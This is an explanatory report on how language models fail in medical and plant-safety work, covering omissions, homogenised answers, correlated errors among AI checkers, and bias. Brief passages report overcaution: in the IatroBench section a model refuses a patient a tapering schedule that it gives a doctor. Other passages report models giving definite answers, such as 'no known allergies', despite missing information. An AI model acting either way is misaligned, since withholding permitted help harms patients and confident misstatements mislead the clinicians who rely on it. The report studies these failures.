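Results vary widely when models check other people's prescriptions. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini on 60 children's prescriptions, some with errors in the dose or the choice of drug. Accuracy ranged from 53.3% to 93.3%, and all four tools were right in both of the test's languages on only 23 prescriptions. The test covered both drug knowledge and calculation, so it does not show how many mistakes were numerical. In the case series *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) report inaccurate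 and inconsistent dosing advice for patients with kidney impairment. A case series can show that such errors happen but not how often.

### Checking a reading against a limit

A similar division of labour suits the pressure vessel. The model finds the reading, its unit and the clause that sets the limit. Ordinary software then converts the units and compares the numbers, which avoids errors such as ranking 2.55 above 2.6.

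A model will still give a wrong answer if it misses a distinction in the text. Gauge pressure, for example, excludes atmospheric pressure, which is roughly 1 bar, while absolute pressure includes it. If the sensor reports gauge pressure and the limit is absolute, a reading of 2.2 bar looks safe even though the vessel is at about 3.2 bar and should have triggered the valve.

In Zhong and colleagues' test, the small model extracted 97.5% of individual values correctly. If errors were independent, a check that needs two values, the reading and the limit, would start from at least one wrong value about 5% of the time:

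1 − 0.975² ≈ 0.05

That is one check in 20, whereas the relief valve is allowed to fail at most once in 150 demands. Log sheets should be easier to read than patient notes, and a larger model would probably do better, but only a test on the plant's own sheets can show the actual error rate. The test should include every unit that appears in the logs, as well as values just above and just below the limit, because a small random sample could easily miss these. The testers should also record the extracted values separately from the verdict, because a verdict can be right by luck, as when the model misreads 1.2 bar as 2.1 bar and both are below the limit.

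## What do models leave out?

A summary can get every dose, date and unit right and still harm a patient because one line of the record is missing from it. Suppose a 71-year-old woman comes to hospital with a chest infection, and a model condenses her 300-page file into four sentences (an invented case):

> She has had a fever and a cough for three days. An X-ray shows pneumonia in the right lung. She takes metformin for type 2 diabetes. Her kidney function was normal in March.

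All four sentences in the summary are true, but they don't mention that penicillin once made the patient's throat swell, which is recorded in a letter on page 212. Amoxicillin, a common treatment for pneumonia, is a penicillin.

If a model summarizes a patient's file in four sentences and leaves out an allergy, a doctor can check all four sentences against the file without discovering the omission. To find the allergy, the doctor would have to read the whole file, which is the work the summary was meant to save. The doctor also can't tell from the summary whether the patient has no allergies or the model left one out.

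*Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a real danger of this kind. Bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug, can leave the lungs sensitive to oxygen indefinitely. If a patient who has taken it later has an operation, the high oxygen levels routinely used in anaesthesia can cause severe and often fatal lung damage. The anaesthetist who advised the researchers recalls that staff used to put a warning sticker on the front of these patients' notes.

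### Precision and recall

Two measures separate the errors in a text from the gaps in it:

precision = correct statements in the output ÷ all statements in the output

recall = required facts in the output ÷ all required facts

Suppose the woman's doctor needs 20 facts from the file, and a longer summary gives 19 of them without an error but leaves out the allergy. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 95%. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, which is low if either measure is low:

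F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 97%

A summary that left out an old tetanus booster instead of the allergy would also score 97%. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a test of medical advice, avoids this by weighting mild, moderate and severe errors 1, 8 and 24. If the allergy has a weight of 24 and the other 19 facts have a weight of 1 each, recall for the summary that omits the allergy falls to 19 ÷ 43, or 44%, and F1 falls to 61%.

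HalluHard's hallucination rate measures only precision, so a model could lower it by leaving out everything except its safest claims.

### Nothing to attend to

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can identify what is missing from a text when they also have the original. The researchers deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, then gave 14 models both versions and asked which lines were missing. A simple program can do this perfectly. The table gives F1 scores for four of the models, all from 2025.

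| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code | Average | Average with gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% | 91.4% | 35.7% | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8% | 58.7% | 29.0% | 40.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2% | 45.0% | 31.3% | 35.5% | 52.1% |

Three of these models also looked for lines that the researchers had added instead of deleted. They scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. The added lines came from Harry Potter and stood out, which is probably part of the reason they were easier to find than deleted lines.

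Fu and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. Each position in the text has a key, a list of numbers that describes what is there. To compute the next token, the model compares these keys with a query from the current position and draws most on the positions that match best. A deleted line has no position and therefore no key for the query to match.

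To test this explanation, the researchers marked each place where they had deleted a line, and scores rose sharply (last column). That result fits the explanation but does not prove it, because a marker would also show a human reader where to look. The models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for medicine, where a good summary may lack only one important fact.

Newer models still often fail to notice what is missing from a picture. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) asks about an essential part that has been edited out of an image. Of nine models tested on 452 such images, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, noticing 70.1% of the removals. GPT-6.1 Sol noticed 46.9%, and people noticed 97.6%. Each model correctly answered at least 94% of the questions about the unedited images. An engineer who relied on such a model to check photographs of machinery for missing guards could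 therefore get a false all-clear.

### Long records and narrow questions

Older models often overlooked facts in the middle of a long text, but Queen and Zou found that recent models no longer have this weakness. If a doctor asks a recent model whether a patient has any allergies, the model will probably find a letter that mentions one. But a request for a summary does not mention allergies, so the model has to identify the letter as important without that cue.

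A model summarizing a long document has to leave out nearly everything in it. If a 300-page file has 120,000 words and the summary has 300, the summary has one word for every 400 in the file. The model is right to drop most of this material, and what counts as an omission depends on the reader. A penicillin allergy is vital to someone treating an infection but hardly matters to someone reading a knee X-ray.

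A narrow question can lead a model to omit even an obvious danger. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 radiology scenarios that each combined a lung nodule with a second, critical finding, such as air trapped in the chest and pressing on the heart and lungs. Four models reported the second finding almost every time when prompted for all significant findings. When prompted for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

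The two GPT models date from 2024, and the scenarios are artificial. Across the seven models Shin tested, the effect ranged from minimal to complete, and one flagship model kept reporting the dangerous findings regardless of the instruction. A hospital can therefore reduce the problem by choosing its model carefully and asking an open question as well as the narrow one.

### What training rewards

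People who rate a model's answers can see a false or unhelpful sentence, but they rarely know what is missing. Training on their preferences therefore probably favours answers that look complete, even when they omit something.

Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, suspects a further imbalance, that developers penalise dangerous statements heavily and dangerous silence hardly at all. A model would then score best by withholding information. *IatroBench* contains 60 clinical scenarios in which caution conflicts with medical need. In one, a patient who has taken a high dose of alprazolam, a sedative, for three years has ten days of pills left and cannot see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus warned of the danger in all five runs but refused each time to give a schedule for reducing the dose. When a psychiatrist asked about the same case, it gave one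 all five times.

The model evidently had the information, but whether it should have given it to the patient is debatable because, according to the benchmark's own reference answer, ten days is too short to come off the drug safely. Gringras predicted that models with more safety training would show a wider gap between what they tell doctors and what they tell patients. The results did not support this prediction, but five models were too few to rule it out.

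Models' tendency to give complete-looking answers can also hide gaps in the source. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) gave two small models reference material that covered only parts of a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to stay within the material cut these rates to 0% and 6%. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that models may detect that a question lacks essential information and still give a definite answer. In a patient summary, such a model might write "no known allergies" when nobody had asked the patient about allergies.

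### Omissions in clinical notes

Few studies of medical summaries examine how errors in the summaries could harm patients. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patient safety.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, graded errors by severity. They had a 2023 version of GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of 25 primary-care consultations under 18 set-ups, producing 450 notes. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

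| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 191 | 1,712 |
| Counted as a share of | 12,999 sentences in the notes | 49,590 sentences in the transcripts |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |

The two rates have different denominators, so they do not show how much more common omissions were. Dividing the omissions by the number of sentences in the notes would give 13%. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm, which is true of a single error. But there were about two major omissions for every three notes, 3.4 times the number of major hallucinations, so omissions would have been the greater risk for a doctor who signed these notes unchecked.

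Better instructions greatly reduced omissions. One revised prompt told the model to record whether the patient had drug allergies, include important negative findings and mark missing details as unknown. Major omissions across the 25 notes fell from 24 to 10. In another series, they fell from 61 to none. By the 3/n formula, no failures in 25 notes is still compatible with a major omission in about 12% of notes. The researchers were also testing their own product and refined the prompts on the same 25 consultations, so the prompts might work less well on new ones.

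Other studies also find omissions common, but they count different things. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports that 47% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits left out relevant information and 42% contained hallucinations. The average potential for harm was low, at 0.57 on a scale up to 7. For stroke treatment, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports average omission rates of 38.5% for single models and 24.5% for a multi-agent system.

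epocrates, a medical reference service, describes a more recent hospital pilot covering 384 discharges. Missing information was the most common problem, at 25%, ahead of factual mistakes at 20% and invented content at 2%. Of 100 summaries with detailed safety feedback, physicians judged that 88 could do no harm and that one was likely to cause moderate harm.

Commercial AI scribes, which write notes from recorded consultations, have the same weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three human audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. It also reports on the group's own census, *One note in three* (2026), which ran three scribes on the same 142 consultations. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one verified failure, and the largest group of failures was missing or wrong allergy and medication information. The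 rate was 24.8% after excluding errors in dates and identity details that a patient record would normally have prevented.

### Omissions in medical advice

A model's advice can omit a test or treatment the patient needs. Wu and colleagues based 100 cases on real questions doctors had sent to specialists, and added 1,000 variants with changes that should not affect the advice. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counts as an omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counts as a commission. An error is severe only if all three physicians rate it severe.

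The researchers tested 20 language models, some of them older, and four clinical tools that search medical literature. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors, and nearly every system had lower recall than precision. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser that recommended nothing. It could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models, though a test that counted only wrong statements would have ranked it first.

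The 80% figure needs careful interpretation. The grading program often scored an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions overall concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might not expect in a reply to a specific question. The rates also depend on the assumption that the doctor treats the advice as a complete plan. General models did better when the prompt asked for complete advice in either 200 or 500 words, so some of the omissions came from the wording of the prompt.

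### A tool that read 6% of the notes

Sometimes a model omits a fact because it never received it. In 2026 Bodanki and colleagues studied a summarising tool built into the electronic records of a seven-hospital system. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool produced 706 summaries and used on average 5.8% of the available notes.

The summaries may have lost less than 94% of the information, because hospital notes repeat one another. A good summary of a recent admission may need only a few of them. But if the tool does not read the old letter about penicillin, improving the model or its instructions cannot put the allergy into the summary. An engineer would have to change how the tool selects notes.

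An automated detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements as hallucinations, or about seven per summary. Yesil Science describes the flagged statements as fabricated, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The researchers validated the detector on only five summaries, where it disagreed with physicians on about 3% of statements. If all those disagreements were false alarms, and the rest of the data were similar, the true rate would be closer to 9%.

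When the tool summarised the same material twice, the two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. In the other pairs, the summaries contradicted each other or one included something the other left out. Generating a second summary is therefore an easy way to find some omissions, but it cannot reveal facts that both summaries leave out.

### How testers count what is missing

*NOHARM* relies on an expert checklist, so a model loses no marks for leaving out something that is not on the list. Eight language models proposed the possible actions before physicians reviewed them, so an action that none of the models proposed could be missing from the checklist as well as from the answers. Experts also need written rules for judging importance. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of medical details without such rules, their agreement was barely better than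 chance. With written rules, agreement between two models rose from 0.18 to 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A list of required items, such as allergies, current medicines, doses and follow-up, is shorter and the same for every patient. Ordinary software can reject any summary with an empty field. Like the markers in *AbsenceBench*, an empty field makes the gap visible to a reader or a program. The form must distinguish "none" from "not mentioned", or the model may turn a gap in the record into a false reassurance. The list also covers only common dangers. A patient who had bleomycin 20 years ago is protected only if someone thought to include past chemotherapy.

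The most thorough way to find omissions is to compare the output with the source. According to Clegg and colleagues, doing this by hand is still the only way to check for them. It is slow even for the consultations that Asgari and colleagues used, which averaged about 110 sentences, and a patient's file is far longer. Repeated facts make the comparison harder, because testers must decide whether a passing mention elsewhere is enough. In the notes that Fox and colleagues examined, about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place.

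Testers often save time by comparing the model's note with one that a clinician wrote. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections and found that every one differed materially from its transcript. The two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 discrepancies per note, and in the collection with more discrepancies, most were missing facts. A model that left out the same facts as the clinician would not be penalized for it. Having another model make the comparison is even faster, but model judges were close to chance at detecting omissions.

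A hospital that wants to know how often its summaries omit an allergy should test them on patients who have one. Suppose one patient in ten has a serious drug allergy and the model leaves out one allergy in 100. Then only one summary in 1,000 is missing an allergy, and a random sample of 300 records has a 74% chance of including no such summaries. In 300 records with known allergies, the hospital could expect to find about three omissions. Checking the summaries would be quick, because the testers would know which allergy to look for.

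## Why do models give the same conventional answers, and when is that dangerous?

A second summary exposes an omission only if it includes the missing fact, which becomes less likely as answers become more alike, or homogenise. A single model can repeat itself, so asking it again adds little. Different models can also give similar answers, which is more serious. A hospital whose model repeats itself can consult another, but no second model will help if every model misses the same rare disease.

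Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 44 models from more than a dozen developers to pick a word, four times each. "Serendipity" made up 41% of all the answers, and 27 of the models gave it at least once. Asked for a tool, the models answered "hammer" 94% of the time. In the Claude, GPT, Qwen and Grok families, later releases conformed more, although the latest flagship models partly reversed the trend.

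### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

One-word answers leave little room for variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested longer ones. They took 100 open questions from real conversations with chatbots, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and had 25 models answer each question 50 times. Software turned every answer into an embedding, the list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared pairs of embeddings by their cosine similarity:

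similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of the 2,500 combinations of model and question. Answers to different questions scored 0.1 to 0.2. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different developers, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a phone case.

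Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated questions were far too weak a baseline. Two answers about time will resemble each other more than either resembles an answer about oxygen, whoever wrote them. They therefore compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the ideas were sorted.

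Answers still converge somewhat under the stricter comparison. Among all pairs of answers to the same question, 28% to 44% had a similarity above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests of single models, 61% did, two to three times the share among different ideas. Newer models show the effect too. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.805. The evidence for similarity between models is weaker, because the averages range from 0.71 to 0.82 and the low end is about the same as for different ideas.

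The critics also reject the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, in which metaphors about time form two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. When they labelled 2,150 of the original study's answers, rivers appeared in 90% and weaving in 3%, alongside many rarer images. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models that make the comparison may be writing as people do. Neither team has a human baseline that could settle this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that models had written most of them.

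The 79% figure stands, but without a human baseline it is hard to say how much of it reflects a shortage of ideas.

This similarity measure is too coarse for safety-critical work. Two hazard lists could have a similarity of 0.95 even if the only difference is that one omits a fatal hazard. An engineer can better judge whether a second list adds anything by counting the hazards that appear in only one list.

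### Why the answers converge

Part of the narrowing happens when software picks the next token. In an invented example, a model about to name the cause of a patient's chest pain assigns a probability of 70% to a muscle strain, 25% to heartburn and 5% to a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. With top-p set to 0.9, the software keeps only the strain and heartburn, which together reach 95%, so the tear never appears. With a temperature of 0.5 and no top-p, the tear appears about once in 220 answers.

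Training makes the model's probabilities more lopsided. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to a typicality bias: people who rate answers tend to favour text that feels familiar. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters do this even when the answers are equally correct, and collecting more ratings does not remove the bias.

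Training on ratings can also turn a modest majority into near-unanimity, as *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves for groups with conflicting preferences. The usual method rewards preferred answers and applies a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the earlier model. If a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B, the ideal result of this training is

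odds of A after training = odds before × (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose both answers were equally likely before training, 60% of raters prefer A, and β is 0.1. Training raises the odds of A to 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A 98% of the time. If 60% of doctors would suggest the common disease and 40% the rare one, a model trained this way would almost never suggest the rare one.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of diversity through each stage of training. They used small versions of Olmo 3, a model whose developer publishes its intermediate versions, and generated 16 answers to each question in 15 tasks. The table shows how each stage changed the variety of meaning in the answers, as a percentage of the variety before post-training.

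| Version | Training on examples | Training on preferences | Automatic rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (writes out its reasoning) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (automatic rewards only) | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety while learning from examples written by only two other models. Instruct, which learned from more sources, lost less variety at that stage but more during preference training. Switching off Think's written reasoning did not restore the variety. The range of vocabulary held steady or grew even as the range of meanings narrowed, so two answers can seem independent because they use different words, even when they say the same thing.

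Training does not always make a model's answers less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models gave more varied answers than the texts they were meant to match, and that further training on examples brought models closer to the texts' level of variety, whether they had started above or below it.

Models are probably also similar because developers train them on much of the same material. All developers use large parts of the public internet, and many also use text written by other models. For instance, some of Olmo's training examples came from DeepSeek-R1 and several OpenAI models. Jiang and colleagues suspect such overlaps but cannot confirm them because most developers do not disclose their training data.

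*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and lists shared data among the possible reasons. Those correlations overstate the problem because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. An event that surprises everyone therefore pushes every error in the same direction, so even independent forecasters would have substantially correlated errors.

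### Sameness as a form of miscalibration

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argue that false statements and uniform answers are forms of the same fault. They widen the meaning of miscalibration so that it covers more than confidence in a single answer, and distinguish four types:

| Type | What should match | Example in the paper |
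|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | The model's answers and a distribution specified in the prompt | GPT-4o picks 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10 |
| Semantic | Confidence in a claim and how often such claims are right | A model insists that "strawberry" contains two Rs |
| Distributional | The range of answers and the range of valid ones | Stories with a Black protagonist all use the same few slang words |
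| Metacognitive | The model's estimate of its own ability and its actual success | A model spends a thousand tokens on 2 + 3 |

Hallucination is mainly a semantic miscalibration, while homogenisation is a distributional one. The random-number and "strawberry" examples come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so newer models may behave differently.

The paper's clinical example is premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before there is enough evidence. If the model is highly confident in a wrong diagnosis, the fault is semantic. If it fails to recognise that it should ask a question or refer the patient, the fault is metacognitive, which can happen even when its confidence is low. If it keeps choosing common diseases over other plausible ones, the fault may also be distributional. Hu, Zhang and colleagues suggest testing models on pairs of cases, one with enough information for a diagnosis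 and one without, and recording the model's confidence and whether it answers, asks a question or declines.

For *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026), Handler, Bedi and Shah removed the correct option from 500 multiple-choice medical questions. Five leading models still chose a wrong option 55% to 81% of the time. Instructions that stressed safety made this less common but did not eliminate it. Exam questions are written to be answered, so these rates are probably higher than a doctor would see. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) found reasoning errors in only 8.8% of 1,008 evaluations, and in 1.7% for the best models, but premature closure was among the most common errors.

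Hu, Zhang and colleagues call their framework "diagnostic rather than causal". It helps a tester work out which mismatch to measure, but it does not show that the four types have the same cause or remedy. They do not always keep to this limit, since they also dismiss fixes such as retrieval as "patches" and urge developers to address the root of the problem. The causes may well differ. Hallucinations come partly from missing facts and from grading that rewards guessing, while raters' preference for familiar answers explains some of the loss of variety. A hospital that supplied a model with better documents could therefore reduce false statements without getting more varied answers.

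The distributional type also needs a reference distribution, and real-world frequencies are the wrong one for safety. Suppose that 1% of patients with certain symptoms have a tear in the aorta. A model that mentions the tear in 1% of its answers about those symptoms would match the real frequency, but a doctor needs to see that possibility in every answer.

### Rare diagnoses and unusual hazards

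Preferring the common answer is sensible when a model can give only one. It becomes dangerous when someone treats that answer as a complete list of what could be wrong.

*MoBayes* (2026) sorted 49 diseases into three groups by how common they are. A language model working alone did much worse on the rarest group, even though it declined to diagnose more of those cases. The paper attributes this to the model giving common diseases too much probability because they appear more often in medical text. The paper also promotes a rival system, so there was an incentive to choose a test that exposed this weakness. In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, four models did well on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung condition, and much worse on a rare disease, even when given all the clinical information. The study tested only one disease of each kind, so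 the difference could come from how hard the rare one is to recognise.

Engineering has equivalents of the rare disease. Suppose painters wrap the vent of a storage tank in plastic to keep paint out. When a pump later empties the tank, no air can get in and the walls collapse. If a model includes this hazard in 2% of its lists, ten runs have only an 18% chance of producing it even once:

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18

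The ten lists would probably agree on overpressure, corrosion and leaks. That agreement would mostly reflect which answers the model is most likely to produce, but an engineer could easily take it as a sign that the analysis is complete.

### Reviewers that share blind spots

Many proposals for safer use of models have a second model check the first. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of hazards. The share that gets past both is

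P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of hazards. If they fail independently, 1% of hazards get past both. If the second misses 60% of the hazards the first missed, 6% get past both.

| Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses | Missed by both | Out of 1,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 10 |
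| 60% | 6% | 60 |
| 100% | 10% | 100 |

Testing each checker separately would not reveal the difference. In the 60% case, the second checker misses 4.4% of the hazards that the first one found, so its overall miss rate is still 10%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence that models tend to make the same errors. Across 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

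This 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both err, whereas the 60% in the table measures how often the second model errs when the first has. The random baseline also makes the argument look stronger than it is, because people and models alike choose some wrong options more often than others. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

A more recent study measures the overlap more directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same 1,000 items, and the errors of any two had an average correlation, φ, of 0.39. For two checkers that each miss a share p, the share missed by both is

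p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 10% and φ = 0.39 this gives 4.5%, not far from the 6% in the example. The judges were not looking for hazards, so the figure is only a rough guide. The same correlation determines how many independent judges a panel of k models is worth:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Buying a better model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were still correlated between two kinds of automated judge, and between each vendor's model and its more expensive version, though disagreement among the human raters may explain some of the correlation.

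People working independently also make the same mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote a missile-defence program from the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. In a million tests of 48 programs, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Agreement between programs is therefore weak evidence that the specification is right. Taking a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

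It matters how different the second checker is from the first, though perhaps less than how good it is. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably written. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, still missing 43%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. A small model from another developer was no better than a review by Opus 4.6.

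*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that a consistent shared error produces no contradiction between answers, so safeguards that look for disagreement do not detect it.

A doctor who checks a model's answers may also miss the cases the model misses, because the model learned from text that doctors wrote. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns against assuming this overlap just because the errors share a name. For example, "anchoring" can mean that a doctor fixates on a first impression or that a model gives too much weight to whatever comes first in the prompt, and the two need not affect the same patients. The paper recommends testing doctors and models on the same cases to measure how much their errors overlap.

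For a plant, this means giving both checkers a set of known hazards and recording which ones each misses. With 300 hazards and a 10% miss rate, the first checker would miss about 30. If the second missed 18 of those, the best estimate of the share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses would be 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The set should include many unusual hazards, since both checkers are most likely to miss those.

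### Asking for more than one answer

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers must change how they train models, because answers stayed similar under min-p, a way of choosing tokens meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one such method does not rule out others. They reworded the request for a metaphor in five ways, and all five made the answers' embeddings more varied. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images more than tripled one measure of their spread.

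The variety of ideas increased much less. The most common idea fell from 48% of the answers that could be classified to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The researchers did not establish whether the answers were any good. That matters more for a diagnosis than for a poem, because an unusual diagnosis is useful only if it is correct.

Asking for a list is more promising. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes prompting a model for several answers and a probability for each. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for many answers worked about as well. On questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 6% of the valid answers when it gave one answer, 48% when it gave ten and 90% when it gave fifty.

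A doctor could therefore ask for ten possible causes, including any that are rare but dangerous, instead of the most likely one. An engineer could ask separately about hazards during normal running, cleaning, painting and repair, which would make the model much more likely to mention the wrapped vent. Someone has to examine every item on these longer lists, however, and most of the additions will be irrelevant. The lists will also still omit any hazard that the model would not produce under any prompt.

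### When models should agree

When a question has one right answer, variation between answers is a fault. Every model should convert 2.6 bar to 260 kPa, and every run should give the same maximum dose for the same patient. Isolating a pump before repair is also safer when everyone gets the same procedure, because staff who move between sites know what to expect.

Some of the variety that post-training removes consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from narrowing among the right ones on six tasks whose answers a program could check. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the lost variety on a set of programming problems, but 83% on a test of following instructions. A fall in variety is therefore not a reason for concern until someone has checked which answers disappeared.

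Agreement between models is useful only when the shared answer is correct for the particular case. If a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a drug, models trained on older text may all still give the old maximum. A hospital that compared three such models would see no disagreement, so it has to check the dose against the current guideline.

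## When do bias and toxic language become safety problems?

Bias here means a change in a model's output caused by a detail that should not matter, such as race or income when two patients have the same illness. Toxicity means abusive or demeaning text. Either becomes a safety problem when it worsens people's care or stops them from seeking it.

### How bias and toxicity enter a model

A model learns bias and toxic language from its training text, which contains people's prejudices. The review *Understanding and training for the impact of large language models* cites early language software that predicted a belligerent white patient would be sent to "hospital" and a belligerent Black patient to "prison".

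Medical text also reflects unequal care. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study in which 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain scores received an opioid in emergency care. They cite another in which half of a sample of white medical students and residents held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and white people. Early chatbots sometimes reproduced such patterns. *AI chatbots not yet ready for clinical use* reports a 2023 test in which ChatGPT offered a Black patient with chest pain a weaker painkiller than it offered a white patient.

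Post-training reduces bias and toxic language because developers reward polite, even-handed answers and penalise insults and stereotypes. Social bias is weaker in newer models but has not disappeared. Post-training can also hide bias from testers, since a model may answer more carefully when a prompt states a patient's race than when only a name suggests it.

### The same case with a different patient

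To test for bias, researchers give a model the same clinical case twice and change only the patient's group. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, did this with 352 records from a children's emergency department. The models rated urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5, first without any social details and then with one added, such as a lack of insurance or the need for an interpreter:

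shift = level with the added detail − level without it

A positive shift is more dangerous because a sick child then waits longer. Although the prompt included an instruction to ignore such details, Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, changed its rating in 16.0% of comparisons. A version that the researchers trained further on triage cases did so in 5.3%. Larger models and medical models were not consistently steadier.

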